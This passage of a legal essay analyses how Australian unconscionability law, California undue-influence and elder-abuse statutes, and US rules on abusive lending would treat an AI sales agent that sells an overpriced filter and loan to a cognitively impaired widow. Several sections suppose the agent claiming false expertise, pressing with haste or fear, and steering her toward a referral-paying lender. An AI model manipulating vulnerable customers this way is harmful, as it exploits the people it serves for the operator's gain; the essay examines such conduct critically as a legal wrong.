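This fits software better than it fits a human sales force. A shop with a hundred salespeople can blame predatory conduct on a few of them. An AI agent's conduct comes largely from its training and system prompt, which are the same for every customer until someone changes them. They come close to being a written record of the "internal method of working". A regulator could read the instructions and then test the agent on invented customers, some of them confused or frightened, without needing to find an elderly person willing to give evidence.

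When a court judges a method as a whole, it also counts the method's benefits. In *Kobelt*, the storekeeper won partly because his system was useful to his customers. An operator could similarly show that its agent answers questions at midnight, that most buyers are content and that returns are low, even if the agent seriously harms the few customers who mention that they are lonely or confused. A regulator would do better to challenge how the agent treats those customers than the agent as a whole.

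Cheong and Zou, law professors at UNSW Sydney, have considered most directly how these rules apply to contracts made with the help of algorithms. They start with *Amadio* and suggest two changes. The first would treat the opacity of a machine-learning system as a possible source of special disadvantage, because customers cannot understand or challenge what it produces. The second would ask what the business should have known about a whole class of customers, instead of what it knew about the person suing. In their example, an insurer prices travel cover using a model that can give different answers to identical inputs and leaves no record of its reasons. They argue that an insurer that uses the model without monitoring it or giving customers meaningful information should count as knowing the risk.

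These proposals would greatly expand the rule. Hardly anyone can see how a machine-learning model works, so if opacity is a special disadvantage then nearly every customer has one, which is what Justice Mason wanted to avoid. The broad version of constructive knowledge also conflicts with *Kakavas*, where heedlessness was not enough. Nor was opacity the widow's main problem, since she would have been in just as much trouble with an agent whose workings were completely open to inspection.

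Their argument about section 21 is stronger. They imagine an algorithm that routinely produces worse terms for poorer customers because its data link certain traits with a lower likelihood of complaining, though no executive wanted that result. They argue that a court could still condemn the system under the statute if the company saw the risk and either removed safeguards or never added any. They go further and say that the system provision requires no knowledge at all, but the cases don't yet support this. The law firm in *Stubbings*, for example, knew that its loans were dangerous. They also recommend the American sliding scale as another flexible test.

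### The widow's sale in Australia

Suppose the widow had bought her filter in Melbourne, with the same figures in Australian dollars. She would have little difficulty proving a special disadvantage, because she is 81, has a cognitive impairment and had nobody to explain the papers. The trial judge in *Stubbings* treated the borrower's readiness to enter such a bad deal as evidence that he was vulnerable, and the widow's agreement to pay $216 a month when she had only $150 to spare looks like similar evidence.

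She also disclosed her condition before she bought. If a company knows what a customer has typed to its machine, which is a separate question, she avoids the difficulty that defeated Kakavas's claim.

Exploitation depends more on the transcript. If the agent told her that the filter would put her mind at rest, and pressed her to sign while she was anxious, she would very probably win. If it only quoted the price and answered her questions, the retailer could argue that it charges everybody $6,000 and did nothing beyond its ordinary business. The High Court has said that equity does not relieve people of improvident deals made in the ordinary course of a lawful business. The retailer might have been indifferent, but indifference was not enough in *Kakavas*. I think she would still have the stronger argument, because the agent kept selling after she said she could not follow the paperwork,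 but the case would be much closer.

The finance partner's position depends on its own lending process. It looks a lot like the lenders in *Stubbings* if it lends through the retailer, asks nothing about income and expects many of these borrowers to default, but not if it asked what she earned and somebody else gave it a false figure.

The retailer might also read the transcript later, perhaps after a complaint, and keep demanding payment. In *Amadio*, Justice Deane described the wrong as trying to "enforce, or retain the benefit of" the deal. Two senior judges have since suggested that keeping a benefit can be unconscionable even when obtaining it was not. Some academics argue instead that the exploitation must happen when the parties make the deal. This disagreement could be important for AI sales because the operator will often have a full transcript to check.

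Under section 21, the widow could rely on the same facts without having to satisfy the *Amadio* requirements, and the $2,000 price of comparable filters would count in her favour. A case against the retailer's whole system would be less certain. Instructing an agent to sell an expensive filter isn't unconscionable, since shops routinely promote their expensive stock. A regulator would also need to show, for example, that the retailer told the agent to use customers' worries as selling points, or saw it do so in testing and launched it anyway.

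### Can anyone design for "against conscience"?

Four of the eleven judges who considered the storekeeper's credit system in *Kobelt*, at trial and in two appeals, thought it unconscionable. One of the four, Justice Edelman, accepted that the statute has "no clear baseline moral standard". Giancaspro complains that *Stubbings* left basic questions open, including what amounts to a system of conduct and when a defendant is wilfully blind, and warns that the statutory rule could become "unworkable". Singapore's highest court has declined to follow even *Amadio*, because it thought the Australian rule leaves judges too much room to decide subjectively. The Singapore court requires an "infirmity" instead, though the widow would probably meet that test too.

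In *Quantum Housing*, the Federal Court of Australia accepted that the standard is "not definable", but added that "business people understand such things, as do ordinary people". That is a fair answer to Quantum, which had set out to trick its own investors. It is less convincing for the storekeeper, who had acted with a degree of good faith and whose conduct divided the country's most senior judges. It also gives less help to the designer of an AI agent, who has to decide beforehand what should make the agent stop, than to a shopkeeper, who can feel uneasy halfway through a sale and stop.

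The decided cases are more useful than the phrase "special disadvantage". A designer can learn from *Stubbings* not to build a process that keeps the business ignorant of its customers' problems, and not to rely on a signed confirmation that the conversation contradicts. The lesson of *Quantum Housing* is not to invent requirements to pressure people. Someone could check an agent's instructions and transcripts for all three practices. The cases give much less guidance on how hard an agent may sell to a customer who has just revealed a weakness, if the agent tells no lies and hides nothing.

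On 2 July 2026 Parliament passed a general ban on unfair trading practices, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Bright Law's *Unfair trading practices ban passed by Parliament* (2026), the ban covers conduct that manipulates a consumer and causes, or is likely to cause, financial or other detriment. It targets practices that may not clearly fall under the existing bans on misleading and unconscionable conduct (Thompson, Hick and colleagues, *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime*, 2026). The Australian Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026) mentions online design features that nudge and steer consumers.

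On that description, the widow would not have to prove a special disadvantage. Her detriment is easy to calculate, since she paid $4,000 more than a comparable filter costs and her loan payments exceed her spare income by $66 a month. The dispute would be over whether the agent manipulated her. A sales goal she could not see would help her case if courts take manipulation to mean hidden influence, but she would need to point to particular messages if they take it to mean pressure.

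## Judging undue influence and elder financial abuse

Australia's new ban leaves courts to decide which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation. California's elder abuse law, which protects residents aged 65 or over, gives judges more guidance. It lists four factors they must consider before finding undue influence. If an AI agent did the persuading, much of the evidence on those factors would be in the chat log.

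### A schoolteacher's resignation

The Californian approach owes a lot to a case about a schoolteacher's resignation. In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had just got out on bail and had not slept for 40 hours when the district superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his best interests at heart and that there was no time to see a lawyer. They said nobody would hear about the arrest if he resigned at once, but otherwise the district would dismiss him and publicise it. He signed the resignation, then sued to get his job back after the criminal case failed the next month.

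In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal rejected Odorizzi's claim of duress because the district had the right to start dismissal proceedings. But it let him sue for undue influence, which it described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Undue influence combines weakness on one side with excessive pressure on the other. Extraordinary pressure on a strong person can be enough, and so can ordinary pressure on a weak one. The persuader need not have lied, and the two people need not have had a relationship of trust. The court held only that Odorizzi's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

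The judges were careful to leave room for salesmanship. A woman who buys a dress on impulse can't cancel the sale because the saleswoman "used all her wiles", and a man who buys desert land after hearing glowing talk of the next Palm Springs has to live with his purchase. To separate such cases from Odorizzi's, the court listed seven signs of "overpersuasion":

- discussing the deal at an unusual or inappropriate time
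- completing it in an unusual place
- insisting on finishing it at once
- placing extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay
- using several persuaders against one person
- the absence of any outside adviser for the weaker side
- telling the person that there is no time to consult one

If "a number of these" occur together, the persuasion may be excessive, but the court did not say how many are needed. It illustrated the list with older cases. In one, four relatives of a man who had been shot dead visited his pregnant widow within days of the funeral and persuaded her to sign away her share of his estate. In another, a broker arrived at a woman's house at 1 a.m. with four companions and told her that the whole deal would fall through unless she signed immediately.

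### From seven signs to four factors

The court in Odorizzi applied a statutory definition of undue influence from 1872. By 2009 San Francisco's probate judges, who decide whether an older person needs someone else to manage their money, wanted a more modern one. Quinn, Goldman and colleagues (2010) reported the city's Superior Court study in *Undue Influence*. They examined 25 court files, ran focus groups with social workers and lawyers, and reviewed research on cults, prisoners of war, domestic violence, confidence tricksters and other subjects. Descriptions of coercive persuasion in all these fields were remarkably similar and shared four features: a vulnerable victim, a powerful influencer, certain tactics and an unfair outcome. California's current definition, in force since January 2014, has the same four parts.

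The researchers also checked the probate codes of all 50 states and found no clear definition. Seven states, including Florida, Georgia and Ohio, had partial definitions, which broadly required a relationship of trust in which one person replaced the other's will with their own. State laws still varied a great deal when *Undue Influence Updated* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019) described them for adult protective services staff. Some statutes used the term without defining it. Minnesota, Missouri and a few other jurisdictions included undue influence in their criminal law, while California did not.

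California prosecutors had tried to use the state's 1872 definition of undue influence in a criminal case. According to Quinn and Heisler, Brock, a man with a law degree, befriended someone with a cognitive disorder, pestered him for cheques and cost him about $600,000. A jury convicted Brock, but in 2006 an appeal court held that the definition was too vague to support a criminal prosecution because it did not give people notice of what they must not do. Critics make the same complaint about unconscionability. The old definition still applies to ordinary contract disputes, where a seller may lose the sale but cannot be sent to prison.

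### How judges use the factors

Not every factor in section 15610.70 has to be present, according to Quinn and Heisler, and none automatically outweighs the others.

**Vulnerability.** In the California Court of Appeal's *Herren v. George S* (2025), a trusts lawyer visited an 86-year-old man with severe dementia and got him to sign an agreement to pay her firm a $100,000 retainer. The judges rejected her argument that nobody could accuse her of abuse until a court had decided that he lacked mental capacity. Incapacity is only one kind of evidence of vulnerability, and a person of sound mind can still be a victim. This helps the widow in the running case, whose impairment is mild and who may well have had the capacity to make a contract.

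**Apparent authority.** The statute's examples include family members, care providers, health and legal professionals, spiritual advisers and experts. The lawyer in *Herren* clearly qualified. In the California Court of Appeal's *Newman v. Casey* (2024), the influencer qualified simply because she was the victim's daughter.

FindLaw's text of the section lists three groups of tactics. The first is control over necessities, medication, sleep, information or contact with other people. The second is affection, intimidation and coercion. The third is the use of haste, secrecy, inappropriate times and places, or claims of expertise to change property rights. The lawyer in *Herren* came while the daughter who managed the man's affairs was out of town, and got his caregiver to leave the room. The man was legally blind, and the lawyer read him two pages of the agreement, summarised the rest and pointed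 to where he should sign.

The evidence in *Newman* was much thinner. A woman of about 86 signed her house over to her daughter, believing that she was only avoiding a rise in property tax. The argument for haste was that the daughter wanted to beat a tax deadline, which was real. The appeal judges called it "an exceedingly close case" but upheld the restraining orders because the trial judge, unlike them, had heard the witnesses. A designer should therefore not assume that an agent may press a customer with a deadline just because the deadline is real.

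To assess the **equity of the result**, judges compare what each side gave and look at whether the deal departed from the person's earlier intentions and suited the length and nature of the relationship. In *Herren*, the man's trust documents had put his daughter in charge if he became incapable, so hiring a lawyer to contest his diagnosis went against his earlier plans. An unfair result is not enough by itself to prove undue influence, so the widow would lose under this section if the price were her only evidence.

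### Who is liable

Section 15610.70 only defines undue influence. Public.Law's *Section 15610.30* gives the liability rule. A "person or entity", which includes a company, commits financial abuse by taking, obtaining or keeping an elder's property for a "wrongful use", with intent to defraud, or through undue influence. Assisting someone else to do so is also financial abuse. An agreement can be a taking. In *Herren* a signed retainer counted although it was unpaid, so the widow's signature would probably be enough even before she paid anything.

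A use is wrongful if, among other things, the taker "knew or should have known" that the conduct was likely to harm the elder. Before 2008 a claimant had to show bad faith. The new wording gives the widow a second basis for a claim, which doesn't require her to prove excessive persuasion. It is much more favorable to her than the Australian decision in *Kakavas*, where the casino's indifference did not make it liable. Read literally, the new wording would cover nearly any sale that an older customer obviously could not afford. A court would probably require more than a bad bargain before finding that an ordinary shop had committed abuse.

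In *Mahan v. Charles W. Chan Ins. Agency, Inc.* (2017), a California Court of Appeal case, Frederick Mahan was 82 and in cognitive decline, and his wife had Alzheimer's disease. The couple had arranged about $1 million of life insurance for their children, at $14,000 a year. According to their complaint, insurance agents discovered the couple's condition and told Frederick that he could get substantially more cover for the same premium. The agents had him sign blank forms and gave his daughter, who ran the family trust, little more than signature pages. The replacement policy cost $101,500 a year and would end on his 91st birthday. The sellers earned a commission of about $100,000.

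They answered that they had taken nothing from the Mahans, because the trust owned the policies and paid the bills. The trial judge agreed and dismissed the couple's claims. The appeal judges reversed this, holding that a seller can deprive an elder of property indirectly. They thought the allegations fitted the four factors "quite well": two people in decline, sellers who professed expertise, haste or secrecy, and commissions out of proportion to the service. The ruling assumed that the allegations were true, so it doesn't establish what the agents actually did. But it shows that the statute applies to commercial sellers, even though its examples bring relatives and carers to mind. (Family members commit most elder financial abuse, according to Mickleburgh (2026).)

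An abuser can be liable without profiting. In August 2026 an appeal court upheld a $6 million award against a wealth adviser whose trading had cut a client's portfolio from about $2.6 million to $475,000 in 16 months, although the adviser had kept none of the lost money (California Courts Newsroom, *Financial Elder Abuse Does Not Require Economic Profit*, 2026). So a retailer could not escape liability by pointing out that the manufacturer or the lender ended up with most of a widow's money.

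The statute does not define "assists". *Mahan* included claims against a brokerage that mostly worked in the background but, the family alleged, took part in everything "from case design to underwriting". Taking and assisting are separate questions. Exlitem's *731K Elder Abuse Verdict Ring v. Harmon California Case* describes a November 2025 trial, won by the defence, in which jurors had to consider both taking and assisting for an employee of a finance company.

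The law is less clear about how much someone who only assists has to know. The "should have known" sentence refers to people who take, obtain or keep property, but not to those who only help. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, in *Misconceptions About the California Financial Elder Abuse Act*, reads the section as covering anyone who assists in wrongdoing "irrespective of intent". The firm represents victims of elder abuse, so its reading may be generous to them. The answer matters to the widow's lender and the model's developer, since neither spoke to her.

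### When courts presume undue influence

In the cases so far, the person complaining has had to prove the pressure, but courts can presume it in relationships of trust. Under the equitable rules that England and Australia share, some relationships raise the presumption automatically, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient. In other relationships, the weaker party must first prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other. If ordinary motives also don't explain the deal, the stronger party must show that the weaker party acted freely, typically by proving that she had independent advice. American courts use similar presumptions, especially for wills and gifts.

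This would greatly help someone who had come to trust an AI agent, because she would no longer need to identify a particular message that broke her resistance. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) observe that courts have generally applied the equitable doctrine of undue influence to influence between humans, whereas an AI agent is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined. The doctrine may still apply, because if a retailer chose the agent's purpose, a court can treat the retailer as the party with influence and the agent as its means of exercising it.

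It is harder to say whether the user's trust amounts to a confidential relationship, which *Odorizzi* describes as one in which a person justifiably trusts in another's integrity and fidelity. The teacher had no such relationship with his employer, partly because they were negotiating the end of his job and each side could be expected to look after itself. A shopper and a shop are in much the same position.

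Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, makes the fullest argument that an AI system can nevertheless create a fiduciary relationship. A fiduciary is someone, like a lawyer or trustee, who must put another person's interests first. Earlier scholars wanted to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries for their users' information. Marks thinks this idea failed because platforms have no defined purpose, users don't really delegate anything to them, and the relationship lacks the trust that fiduciary law requires. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and those systems do invite trust.

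Whether a duty arises would depend on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. The duty would fall on the company that deploys the system and would cover only what the system undertook to do. It would forbid kickbacks and exploiting users' emotional reliance, and the company could not remove it through its contract terms. Marks argues that courts can start recognizing this duty now, without new legislation.

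Several other writers doubt parts of this or make it look less settled. The law firm ZwillGen writes that developers currently have no inherent fiduciary relationship with end users, though firms such as wealth managers and healthcare providers do when they deploy AI. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission, points out that developers, hosts and providers each control a layer of an agent, which makes it unclear who owes the user loyalty. Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that nothing should run a business if the law cannot subject it to duty and accountability. Ira Robbins, a law professor at American University, opposes extending the legal privilege for conversations with lawyers and therapists to conversations with AI, because that privilege rests on fiduciary duties and accountability.

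Marks can answer Rhee that the duty would belong to the company, not the machine. The point about divided control is more serious when a retailer has assembled an agent from several suppliers' parts, although the retailer still decides what to sell with it. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* would put a duty of loyalty on both developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and healthcare. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) wants designers to adopt a fiduciary standard as a design principle. These proposals suggest that existing law does not clearly impose the duty.

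Marks's scheme is also less clear about cases between its two extremes, which are products sold as a substitute for a fiduciary and those "onto which users project authority the system never claimed". An operator can control what its agent claims to be, but it can't fully prevent a lonely customer from seeing the agent as something else.

On the facts so far, the widow probably doesn't get the presumption, because she was on a retailer's website, talking to its agent about its product. Her case is stronger if the agent told her that it was on her side and would find what was right for her. It would be much stronger if she had bought the filter on the advice of a companion app that she had talked to every evening for a year, and the app's owner was taking a commission. Clare Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* describes people turning to such products for friendship, romance and therapy.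 The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) summarises her argument that users can become vulnerable through the attachment itself. A company that had built up that attachment could hardly claim that it didn't know about the vulnerability.

### Reading a chat log against the statute

Quinn and colleagues write that undue influence normally happens "behind closed doors without witnesses". In *Herren*, the lawyer cited legal privilege and declined to discuss the agreed purpose of her work, and the judges relied heavily on what a caregiver and a psychologist had seen before and after the meeting. With an AI agent, there is usually a complete record of what each side wrote. The table lists what to look for in that record.

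| Evidence under the statute | What to look for in the chat log | Fit with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, and whether the influencer knew | Remarks about illness, grief, confusion or isolation; the same question again after a clear answer | Good if the customer mentions it |
| Apparent authority and claims of expertise | Titles such as "water safety specialist"; promises to act in the customer's interest; advice on health or money | Good |
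| Control of information or contact with others | Replies that discourage comparing prices or asking someone else; evasive answers about cheaper models | Good |
| Affection or intimidation | Claims of friendship; warnings of harm if the customer does not buy | Fair, since ordinary politeness can look like affection |
| Haste | Deadlines; the number of times the agent urged a purchase; minutes between the first price and the signature | Good |
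| Secrecy | Suggestions that the customer keep the purchase to herself | Fair |
| Inappropriate time or place | Who raised the purchase, and what the customer had just said | Poor |
| Equity of the result | What the customer first asked for; the price and payments, from the contract | Good |

Time and place are the signs of undue influence that apply least well to AI agents. The superintendent went to Odorizzi's home and the broker turned up at 1 a.m., and in both cases the choice showed that the persuader wanted to catch someone off guard. An AI agent is available at all hours, and the customer chooses when to use it, usually from home. A sale at home at 3 a.m. may show only that she couldn't sleep. A rule that treated every night-time sale as suspect would mostly inconvenience people who have ordinary reasons to buy at night, such as shift workers.

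The case of the new widow suggests a better way to apply this factor. The second day after the funeral was the wrong time because of her state of mind, and the court inferred that her in-laws had chosen the day for that reason. An agent that only answers whoever arrives hasn't chosen the time. But it makes a similar choice, which its log would record, if it brings up a purchase just after a customer has described a bereavement, or if it remembers the remark and sends her an offer the next morning.

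Two of the other *Odorizzi* signs also need adapting. An AI agent is a single persuader, however many programs are behind it, unless it passes the customer to a "supervisor" or a "finance expert" that is really the same model under another name. A customer can also close the window, unlike a patient in another of the court's examples, who was lying in a hospital cast while a human agent spent two hours persuading her to settle an injury claim. She signed to make him stop. Being able to leave easily is a fair defence to a charge of wearing someone down, but a weaker one if the customer stayed because she believed the AI agent was helping her.

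The statute refers to secrecy in bringing about the change in property rights, as when the lawyer in *Herren* arranged her visit without the caregivers' knowledge. A shop that keeps its sales instructions private isn't obviously doing that, and most people know that shops want to sell things. A message telling the widow that she didn't need to mention the purchase to her family would be a much clearer example.

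Haste and claims of expertise are the easiest factors to apply to an AI agent, because anyone can check its words and timings. A reviewer could search thousands of logs for invented credentials or for urging that continued after a customer hesitated. Combining the results into a judgment is harder. Quinn and colleagues had imagined a test that required four to six of perhaps six to ten criteria, but the legislature did not adopt a threshold. Quinn later helped develop a screening tool for social workers around the four factors, but she and Heisler stress that it is not for diagnosis. A judge finally has to decide whether the persuasion overcame the person's free will, and no log can show that directly.

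### The widow's claim in California

She has a strong case on vulnerability, because everything she told the agent about herself matches something on the statutory list. The log may not show that she is 81 or has a cognitive impairment, but the retailer "should have known" enough from what she wrote, provided the law treats messages to its agent as messages to the retailer.

The result is also plainly unequal in both the price and the loan payments. Her first message could be further evidence of this if she asked about a replacement cartridge but bought a $6,000 system, because the sale then departed from what she intended.

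The remaining factors, authority and tactics, depend on what the agent said, and the invented facts don't include its replies. Suppose the agent had called itself a water specialist, warned her that her tap water might be making her ill, and told her to sign that afternoon so that she could stop worrying. It would have claimed expertise and used intimidation and haste on someone with no adviser, and a court would very likely find undue influence. If it had instead given the price, answered her questions accurately and sent her the forms, her undue influence claim would probably fail.

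She could still argue that the retailer took her money for a wrongful use. When an agent hears a customer say she can't follow paperwork and then sends her a 60-month loan agreement, its operator has some reason to expect harm. The argument becomes quite strong if the retailer also knew what she earned. If only the lender knew, the retailer would say it couldn't tell that she couldn't afford the payments.

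The *Odorizzi* judges described how the school district could have behaved, and their description may be the most useful passage in this material for a designer. The superintendent would have seen the teacher during business hours, explained the law and the alternatives, told him that he was free to consult anyone he liked, and let him come back with his answer the next day. The judges thought a complaint would then have been "extremely unlikely". An AI agent can do most of that. It can set out the price and the total cost of the loan, mention that cheaper filters exist, and leave the offer open overnight. Telling the widow that she was free to consult someone would help her less, because she had already told the agent that she had nobody to ask.

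## Judging abusive practices and predatory loans

The widow's loan would be a problem even if the agent had been careful in everything it told her about the filter, because she has $150 to spare each month and has to pay $216.

American law deals with predatory loans in two ways. A general ban on "abusive" practices in consumer finance leaves regulators and judges to decide what is abusive. There are also fixed rules that depend on facts such as the interest rate or the type of loan, so nobody has to find out what the borrower understood. The ban could cover most of the ways an AI agent might exploit a borrower, though people still dispute its limits. The fixed rules are much easier to turn into software, but few of them apply to, for example, a loan for a water filter.

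### What the ban covers

Congress banned abusive practices in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. Earlier law prohibited "unfair" and "deceptive" practices, but in 2007 Sheila Bair, who chaired the agency that insures bank deposits, had told Congress that unfairness could be "a restrictive legal standard". To prove unfairness, a regulator must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. Bair suggested adding "abusive" as a more flexible standard for "practices that make us all uncomfortable".

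The definition is in 12 U.S.C. 5531(d). A firm may not materially interfere with a consumer's ability to understand a term of a financial product. It also may not take "unreasonable advantage" of any of these:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests in choosing or using it
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the firm to act in their interests

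The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained these words most fully in its 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices*. It has since withdrawn the statement, but the statute has not changed.

Interference can be physical or a matter of timing. In one complaint, the Bureau alleged that a cheque-cashing company made employees count the customer's money on top of the receipt so that the customer couldn't see the fee. According to the Bureau, TD Bank didn't give customers written notice of its overdraft terms until after they had agreed orally to the service.

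A regulator can prove interference by showing that the firm meant to confuse people, that confusion was the natural consequence of what it did, or that someone was actually confused. The regulator therefore doesn't need to show that anyone at the retailer wanted the widow to misunderstand. If the agent gave the interest rate once and followed it with five cheerful messages about clean water, a court might find that the messages distracted her from the rate, an effect the Bureau called "overshadowing".

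### When taking advantage becomes unreasonable

Most businesses profit to some extent from what their customers don't know, so a lot depends on the word "unreasonable". The CFPB began with a dictionary definition, "exceeding the bounds of reason or moderation". That doesn't settle much, but the Bureau also suggested more practical questions.

One consideration is whether the firm benefits when its customers do badly. Lenders normally want borrowers to repay, but before the 2008 crisis many mortgage lenders sold their loans to investors and lost nothing if the borrowers defaulted. The Bureau thought it often unreasonable for a firm to benefit from, or be indifferent to, a bad outcome that results from a customer's confusion, weakness or trust.

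Another question is whether the firm would have gained as much if the customer had understood the deal or had somewhere else to go. The Bureau treated any extra gain as a windfall. JPay had charged fees on prepaid cards for people leaving prison, who had previously received their money free in cash or by cheque. The Bureau counted the entire fee as an unreasonable advantage. It didn't think a regulator had to put a figure on the gain, and even a small gain could count as unreasonable.

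The Bureau also took the view that a firm is liable for exploiting a customer's lack of understanding even if the firm did not cause it. Someone else may have misled her, or she may have made a mistake that most people would not make. The Bureau had already applied this reasoning to Zero Parallel, which sold the details of would-be borrowers to lenders whose loans were likely to be void, at least in part, under state law.

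This view matters a great deal for AI agents, because customers who are confused usually were before the chat began. An agent that states every term accurately could still take unreasonable advantage of a customer who has said she can't follow them. Showing that most customers understood the terms wouldn't help the operator much, because the Bureau thought a practice could be abusive towards some consumers and lawful towards the rest.

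The Bureau treated the deal itself as evidence of what customers understood, which partly answers a lender who might fairly object that it can't know what they are thinking. If a transaction carries serious costs and gives people little or no benefit, it is generally reasonable to infer that those who accepted it did not understand it. The trial judge in *Stubbings* reasoned similarly about the borrower's vulnerability.

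The Bureau read "inability" to protect one's interests as covering cases where doing so is merely impractical, for example because the steps are burdensome or the person doesn't know about them. It included customers who must accept a standard contract. Almost every consumer loan uses one, so this reading would cover nearly everybody if the word "unreasonable" did not limit it. The Bureau added that serving people who have little money is not abusive in itself.

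The Bureau considers it reasonable for people to rely on a firm that says it will act in their interests, or that takes on the job of helping them choose among lenders. It sued SettleIT, a debt-settlement company, for telling consumers that it would work only for them while giving priority to debts owed to its own affiliates. A retailer's agent would be doing something very similar if it offered to "find the right loan for you" and then always recommended the finance partner that pays the retailer.

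Most of the Bureau's examples come from its own complaints and settlements, so they show how the Bureau read the statute. Judges had ruled on few of those readings.

### The Bureau's changing view of the ban

Three years earlier, under a different director, the Bureau had been much more cautious. The CFPB's *Statement of Policy Regarding Prohibition on Abusive Acts or Practices* (2020) said the Bureau would focus on conduct whose harm to consumers outweighed its benefits. It would generally not call conduct abusive based on the same facts that made it unfair or deceptive. It would normally not seek civil penalties from a firm that had made a good-faith effort to comply, though it could still seek compensation for consumers.

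The statement was partly a response to industry complaints. A credit card issuer had told the Bureau that the unclear definition "chills beneficial innovation", and a policy organisation said it left financial institutions "mired in confusion". William MacLeod, a speaker at a 2019 Bureau symposium, reported that clients were withdrawing some products or not offering them to certain groups.

These critics had a reasonable argument. In 30 of the 32 enforcement actions in which the Bureau had claimed abusiveness, it had also alleged unfairness or deception, often over the same conduct, so it was difficult to say what "abusive" added.

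Others thought the complaints exaggerated. Adam Levitin, another speaker at the symposium, said there was no evidence that uncertainty was affecting business practices. The Bureau acknowledged that courts had consistently found the statute clear enough to give the fair notice the Constitution requires. One court held that it provided "at least the minimal level of clarity" needed for noncriminal economic regulation. That makes the ban clear enough to enforce, but not clear enough to tell a designer whether an agent may send one more message.

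The Bureau rescinded the 2020 statement in March 2021, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Rescinds 2020 Policy Statement on 'Abusive' Practices Under UDAAP* (2021) reported. It issued a replacement in 2023 but withdrew it in May 2025, under new leadership, along with 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

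It changed less than one might expect. The Bureau described its guidance as non-binding in the CFPB's *Withdrawal of Guidance Documents* (2025). According to NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center, the notice did not question the analysis or conclusions of any of the documents. A court can still find the reasoning of 2023 persuasive, but it has no duty to follow it. What binds a lender today is the text of section 5531(d) and the few decisions that interpret it. (The Bureau itself now brings few cases. By the count in CEI's *From heavy hand to light touch*, it brought one enforcement action under its acting director in 2025, against 27 in 2024.)

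The text may change too. In July 2026 the Bureau planned to take a first step towards clarifying the ban in November, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026). On 31 August, House Republicans introduced a bill that would go much further, the *Consumer Financial Protection Accountability and Reform Act of 2026*. Some of its changes would matter directly to someone like the widow:

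| Current law | The bill |
|---|---|
| Interference with understanding need not be intentional | It would have to be intentional |
| Exploiting a lack of understanding is enough | The consumer must also have reasonably relied on something the firm did or said to induce reliance |
| Exploiting an inability to protect one's interests is enough | This branch disappears |
| No need to prove substantial injury | Substantial injury required, and its benefits must not outweigh it |

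The bill would also presume that a consumer could have avoided any injury from a practice that the firm disclosed clearly and in time. Overcoming that presumption would take "clear and convincing evidence". An AI agent can disclose terms clearly and in time in every sale, so the presumption would give operators a strong defence even where the customer had said she didn't understand them.

Supporters of the bill think the Bureau's own conduct prompted it. R Street's *Congressional Republicans Put Forth Meaningful CFPB Reforms* argues that the agency changed the meaning of "abusive" to suit each director. The Bureau's three positions in five years give that criticism some support. But besides making the standard precise, the bill would remove the branch that best describes a person with dementia or with nobody to ask. A coalition of consumer and civil rights groups opposed an earlier draft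 in a letter published by Americans for Financial Reform (2026).

### Rules that ignore the borrower's state of mind

A lender can comply with the fixed rules without assessing its customer's judgment. The main federal rules are below. The "benchmark" is the average rate lenders offer to low-risk mortgage borrowers.

| Rule | Loans it covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost mortgage rules | Loans secured on the borrower's main home | Annual rate more than 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark for most first mortgages, or 8.5 for second mortgages; or fees above 5% of the loan, with a separate limit for small loans; or a penalty for early repayment that exceeds 2% or can apply after three years |
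| Ability-to-repay rule | Most mortgages | No single number; the lender must make a reasonable, good-faith check of income, debts and other facts |
| Limits on paying brokers | Most mortgages | No pay that depends on the loan's terms, such as its interest rate |
| Military Lending Act | Most consumer credit, other than mortgages and car loans, for active-duty service members and their dependants | 36% a year, counting many fees as well as interest |

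A mortgage that crosses the high-cost threshold can still be legal, but it carries extra duties and cannot include some terms, such as most balloon payments, which are large sums due at the end of a loan. The borrower must also receive advice from an approved housing counsellor before the lender can make the loan. This gives an isolated borrower someone to ask without first having to prove that she is isolated.

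Under the ability-to-repay rule, a lender gets the strongest legal protection if the mortgage meets certain conditions and its rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark. Until the Bureau changed the rule in December 2020, the usual test was whether the borrower's total debt payments were at most 43% of income. The main test is now the loan's price, which is easier to verify but is a weaker indicator of whether a particular borrower can pay.

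The limit on brokers' pay addresses their financial motive. Before the crisis, a broker could earn more by placing a borrower in an expensive loan when she qualified for a cheaper one. An AI agent earns no commission, but an operator can recreate the incentive by telling it to favour the loan with the largest referral fee, or by rewarding it in training for the revenue from each conversation. Inspecting an agent's instructions for such a goal would be a natural extension of the rule. The Bureau has been moving in the other direction, and Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026) reports that it is considering rescinding the limits.

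### How the payday rule turned a standard into a calculation

In 2017 the CFPB tried to derive a fixed rule for payday loans from the ban on abusive practices. Payday loans are small, expensive loans that usually fall due on the borrower's next payday. Many borrowers can't repay in full, so they borrow again and pay a new fee each time. According to its 2020 statement, the CFPB concluded that it was both abusive and unfair to make these loans without determining whether the borrower could repay.

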